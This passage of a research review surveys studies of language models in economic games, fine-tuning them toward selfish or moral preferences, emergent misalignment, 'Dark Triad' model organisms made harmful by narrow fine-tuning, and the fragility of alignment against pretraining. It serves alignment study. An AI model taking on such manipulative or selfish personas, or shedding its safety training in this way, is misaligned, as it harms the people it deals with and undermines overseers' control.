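| Models | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good | Share given as dictator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47 → 30 |
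| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41 → 32 |

The Claude row best isolates the effect of reasoning because it compares the same model with thinking off and on, while the models in the other rows also differ in their training. With thinking on, Claude still cooperated almost every time, though it gave less in the dictator game. Written reasoning therefore has a large effect on some models and a small one on others, and part of the sharp drop in the other rows may come from differences in training.

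The effect on punishment was mixed. When one player took points from another, o1 paid to punish the taker in 59 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. But DeepSeek-R1 punished as readily as V3 in that game. In the ultimatum game, R1 demanded about 22 per cent of the money, while V3 accepted 10 per cent.

The title of Li and Shirado's paper comes from a 2012 experiment in which people who decided faster gave more, a result that other researchers dispute. The resemblance between the models and people is weak evidence that the models inherited anything. People cooperate in about 37 per cent of one-off prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). GPT-4o cooperated far more than that and o1 far less. The tendency that reasoning suppressed in GPT-4o was much stronger than the human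 one, and Li and Shirado attribute it to training on human feedback.

One proposed explanation for the models' greed is that it comes from reasoning techniques first developed for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. A simpler explanation is that keeping the points earns a player more whatever the others do, and a model that works through the payoffs will arrive at this result.

They also put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o gave less as the game went on and o1 gave more. By the end, fewer than half of their choices were cooperative. GPT-4o's generosity therefore depended partly on what others did.

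### Free riding when players can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Contributions within each group were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. In one group, members could also spend a token to give another member a token or to take three away.

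The researchers defined free-riding as giving 5 tokens or fewer. The four conventional models never did this and contributed between 14 and 19 tokens on average. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode 69 per cent of the time, while o1-preview contributed 9.2 tokens on average and free-rode 51 per cent of the time.

A third reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more on average as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. This suggests that reasoning doesn't always make models selfish. But the highest setting also had the most free riding, at 30 per cent, and the researchers could afford only one run of it and one of o1-preview.

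The conventional models also had to justify their decisions in words, so writing out reasons can't by itself explain the difference. Their reasons were not always good. Llama 3.3 70B's stated reason for contributing everything was that this would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own. But in a pot shared by all seven players, each token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the player who contributes it, so the argument fails unless the contribution also attracts enough rewards from other players. The conventional models may have cooperated more than stronger reasoners partly because of bad arithmetic rather than a tendency to share.

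People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Every model rewarded more than it punished, and the conventional models other than GPT-4o mini almost never punished.

### Trust that depends on the instruction

*Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* describes a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, the model received $10 and could send any part of it to a program. The program got triple the amount sent and returned none, half or all of that. If the program returned half, sending $10 brought back $15, so a model could earn at most $150 over the ten rounds, compared with $100 if it sent nothing.

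When told to maximise profit, o1-mini and o3-mini each earned 67 per cent of the possible total against this program, the same as a player who sends nothing. Against the program that returned everything, o1-mini earned 33 per cent and o3-mini 40. Reasoning alone can't explain these low earnings, because DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, earned 90 per cent against the first program and 75 against the second. It reasoned that it could send a small amount first and see what came back. In the excerpt the researchers quote, o1-mini treated the game as if it had only one round.

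Replacing the profit instruction with others showed that o3-mini was still willing to trust. When told to be helpful, it earned 98 per cent of the maximum from the program that returned half and 96 per cent from the one that returned everything. When told to seek risk, it sent all its money even to the program that returned nothing, and finished with nothing. A model that can go from sending nothing to sending everything when its instructions change has little protection against cheats.

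### Newer models and the last round

Results from 2026 studies conflict with the idea that reasoning makes models uncooperative. In Affonso's benchmark, turning on thinking lowered the cooperation rate from 39.8 to 39.3 per cent in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.0 per cent for V3. Differences between developers accounted for more of the variation in cooperation than whether a model reasoned.

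However, the ordinary versions also wrote some text about their choices, so Affonso compared more reasoning with less. R1's additional cooperation wasn't obviously an improvement. It cooperated after 23 per cent of its partners' defections, compared with 9 per cent for V3, which made it easier to exploit. After its partners had cooperated, it cooperated slightly less often than V3.

Reciprocity protects people because it depends on what a partner does, so it should be measured by comparing cooperation with different partners, not by averaging across them. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against two kinds of program. A generous program rewarded cooperation and tolerated some defection, while an extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating.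 The reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91 per cent of the time with the generous program and 18 per cent with the extortionate one.

*SODE* (2026) reports a similar but weaker pattern in open models. On average, reasoning models treated the two kinds of opponent differently, though the difference was slight for Olmo. Gemma, which was only instruction-tuned, treated both much the same, and Llama tended to cooperate more with the extortionate one. Written reasoning can also support cooperation directly. In one example from *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B kept contributing to a public good after weighing the immediate gain from stopping against the long-term benefit of continuing.

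A model might reciprocate from habit, or because it has calculated that it will benefit. The last round helps to tell these apart, because the partner can no longer retaliate against a defection. With the generous program, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round, while Claude always cooperated. Gemini 3 cooperated if its partner had a good reputation. Otherwise, it was more likely to cooperate if its partner's face had shown cooperative emotions. In Affonso's tests, Gemini 3 Pro went from 54 per cent cooperation in the ninth round to zero in the tenth, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at about 57 per cent. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in a known last round.

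GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have reciprocated because doing so benefited it. Claude's behaviour looks more like a habit, though a considerably stronger one than people have. Affonso suspects that it comes from Anthropic's training methods. If so, Claude did not inherit the habit from human writing.

The older models are also a poor baseline. De Melo and colleagues tested the models on a game in which cooperating is best for both players. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while the newer models always did. So some of what looked like a social tendency in the older models was probably confusion about the payoffs.

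### Reinforcement learning on success

Nearly all these comparisons fail to separate the effects of written reasoning from those of the training that produced it. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their two generations of models also differ in size, training data and human feedback. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to test the same model just before and just after it, with written reasoning turned off both times. Any drop in cooperation would then have to come from the changed parameters. Retraining the model on a few examples could show whether the tendency to cooperate was gone or only hidden.

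The existing evidence is indirect. When de Melo and colleagues reduced the newer models' thinking, those models still did better than the older ones in the game where cooperating is best for everyone, so they must have acquired some of that skill in training. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, but R1 cooperated less than V3 in Li and Shirado's tests and more in Affonso's, so even the direction of the effect depends on the test.

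Most plausibly, training on checkable tasks makes models better at working out which choice gives the best result. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 described earlier fit this explanation, since they weighed gains and losses about equally. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude in the last round suggests that whether a model then makes that choice depends on its other training. Nobody has yet shown whether training on checkable tasks removes inherited safeguards or leaves them intact.

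### Teaching a model to be selfish or moral

Fine-tuning can target a disposition directly. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, started with GPT-4o and used a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. GPT-4o returned cooperation 98 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people, and changing the payoffs made little difference. It remained highly cooperative whether the prompt described it as self-interested or moral.

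They then fine-tuned two copies on 400 worked examples each. A formula determined the right answer in every example:

u(x) = (1 − κ) × (points against a typical partner) + κ × (points if the partner also follows x)

Here x is the player's strategy, and κ is the weight on a moral question associated with Kant, "What if everyone acted as I do?" The selfish version had a κ of 0 and the moral version 0.5. The typical partner behaved like people in an earlier experiment, cooperating 33 per cent of the time when moving first, 28 per cent in response to cooperation and 11 per cent in response to defection.

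In one of the training games, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the partner gets 34. Suppose a selfish player moves first, and the partner cooperates with probability 0.28 if the player cooperates and 0.11 if it defects. The player should cooperate, because it expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34, or 47.2, from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38, or 43.7, from defecting. If it moves second and the partner has cooperated, it should defect, because it then gets 90 instead of 81.

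The moral player should return cooperation. Averaged over both roles, returning cooperation earns 49.7 points against the typical partner, and betraying the partner earns 51.2. But against a copy of itself, returning cooperation earns 81 and betrayal earns 62. Weighting the two scores equally gives 65.3 for returning cooperation and 56.6 for betrayal.

The fine-tuned models then played six versions each of the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game. Of the three, only the prisoner's dilemma had been in the training examples. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each player made the choice on the left.

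| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when moving first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Return cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Trust a partner with money | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Repay that trust | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Accept an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

Fine-tuning on four hundred examples was enough to stop the selfish version from returning cooperation at all. The change carried over only partly to the trust game, where a selfish player would never repay. In the ultimatum game, the selfish version did the opposite of what a selfish player would do. When the proposer kept 85 points and offered 15, it always refused, although refusing left it with 10. The moral version refused 98 per cent of these offers, yet according to Lu and colleagues, a player with its formula would accept any offer. Fine-tuning had made both versions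 give up points to punish low offers, which neither formula calls for.

The models seem to have learned common answers as much as the formulas behind them. The selfish version always cooperated when it moved first, even though defecting would have scored higher in five of the six payoff schemes if its partner behaved as training assumed. Lu and colleagues suggest this happened because they had chosen many training games in which a selfish first mover should cooperate. The right answer for a selfish second mover in training was always to defect, which may also explain the refusals in the ultimatum game.

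Lu and colleagues also tested the models on tasks unlike the training games. In one, they asked the model to imagine riding in a self-driving car that could save 20 pedestrians by sacrificing its passengers. The selfish version rated its willingness to buy a car that would save the pedestrians at 88 out of 100 when riding with a co-worker, but at 20 when riding with a relative. The moral version's rating was about 66 in both cases. Yet the selfish version had almost no interest in buying a car that protected its passengers, which is what a selfish passenger should want.

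In another task, two copies of a model set prices for competing firms. The competitive price was 1.47, and a price of 1.93 would have maximised the firms' joint profit. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, the selfish version's prices scattered around the competitive level, while the moral version's were often slightly below it. The formula implies that the moral version should have preferred higher prices, because it considers what a firm would earn if its rival charged the same price. The moral version may have priced low because a fair-minded seller would do so in ordinary writing, which would mean that it had changed persona rather than adopted a utility function. Lu and colleagues ran each pairing only three times under each prompt, so the price differences are suggestive at best.

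### A narrow lesson that changes a character

Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that followed training on insecure code, is the clearest case of a change of persona. Researchers later found it after other kinds of narrow training. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes models that became harmful after fine-tuning on simple wrong answers, and others that produced hate speech and harmful stereotypes after fine-tuning on incorrect trivia. Other researchers found that narrow fine-tuning can activate internal features associated with a bad persona. These models had changed character by the checks in the table at the start of this section, because traits unrelated to the training changed too.

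Lulla and colleagues deliberately tried to give language models the "Dark Triad" of personality traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). They first gave 318 people questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games involving risk and deception. Taking pleasure in other people's suffering linked the three traits most strongly. They then fine-tuned leading models on psychological questionnaires. Training on as few as 36 items changed how the models behaved on several other tests, and their behaviour closely resembled that of people with these traits.

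Training on thirty-six questionnaire items can't teach a model how a narcissist handles a moral dilemma, so the model must already have connected the answers with the behaviour, presumably during pretraining. This is good evidence for the persona selection model, according to which training on one trait also produces related ones. But the link could come from psychology papers rather than from ordinary writing about cruel people, since research on the Dark Triad is widely available.

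The selfish version of GPT-4o does not seem to have changed in this way. Lu and colleagues report that fine-tuning made it better at resisting attempts to extract harmful answers. This may be because their training prompts asked for the highest payoff, so selfish answers, like insecure code written on request, did not indicate bad character. Questionnaire answers, however, describe the character directly.

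Training in good conduct made Mistral 7B bet less. Narrow training can also make a model less cautious without anyone intending it. For example, training a model on a company's examples of bold sales tactics might make the model reckless.

### Whether pretraining pulls a model back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that post-training is fragile because pretraining is so much larger. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the stiffer spring stretches less. In a model, the amount of training data plays the part of stiffness, so

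size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same for every dataset

If a developer used 10 trillion tokens for pretraining and 10 million to make the model safe, further training on something else would disturb the model's fit to the safety data about a million times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues report that models of various types and sizes tend to keep the patterns of pretraining, and that the more thoroughly a developer has aligned a model, the faster it returns to those patterns when trained in the reverse direction. This tendency to return was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

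Developers train a model on one dataset after another, and the most recent examples may influence it more than their number suggests. The theory treats the model as if it compressed all the data together, so a million is only a rough indication of scale.

In the other experiments, fine-tuning seemed to meet little resistance, since 400 examples reversed GPT-4o's behaviour in one game and 36 changed a model's character. But GPT-4o had cooperated at about three times the human rate, which suggests that much of its cooperation came from post-training. Ji and colleagues' theory predicts that a tendency added in post-training will be easy to reverse. Lu and colleagues may therefore have reversed what the developer added without testing whatever GPT-4o inherited from people.

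The theory also concerns how well a model fits its pretraining text as a whole. A few hundred examples about two-player games can reverse what a model does in such games while barely affecting its predictions about sour milk. If the number of relevant passages matters more than the total amount of pretraining text, the habits people write about constantly should be the hardest to overturn. Caution about spoiled food would then last longer than reluctance to take irreversible action, which people seldom write about.

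A change of persona also needs few examples, but here the reason is that the new character already exists in the model. The examples only have to make it more likely, and most of what pretraining taught can stay in place. The old character stays in the model too, so the change should be easy to reverse.

Even if a fine-tuned model tended strongly to revert to its pretrained behaviour, it wouldn't necessarily be cautious. It would regain the base model's whole range of characters, reckless as well as careful, and which one appeared would depend on the prompt.

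### Lessons that the body repeats

Training changes human dispositions too. Surgeons get used to cutting into flesh, and professional traders learn to tolerate losses. But a surgeon who no longer flinches at blood still pulls her hand away from a hot pan, because her body produces pain regardless of her training. Spoiled food still makes her sick, and a colleague she cheats still gets angry with her. These signals continue throughout life and strengthen safeguards that have become too weak.

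After pretraining, a model has no equivalent of the pain or nausea that pushes people away from harmful behaviour. Ji and colleagues describe a pull towards whatever the training text contained most of, but this pull does not get stronger when the model makes a harmful mistake. If a company rewards an agent for speed, no pain or nausea counteracts the reward. The developer has to correct the model by retesting the safeguard after each round of training and retraining the model when the safeguard fails, which works only for dangers that someone has thought to test.
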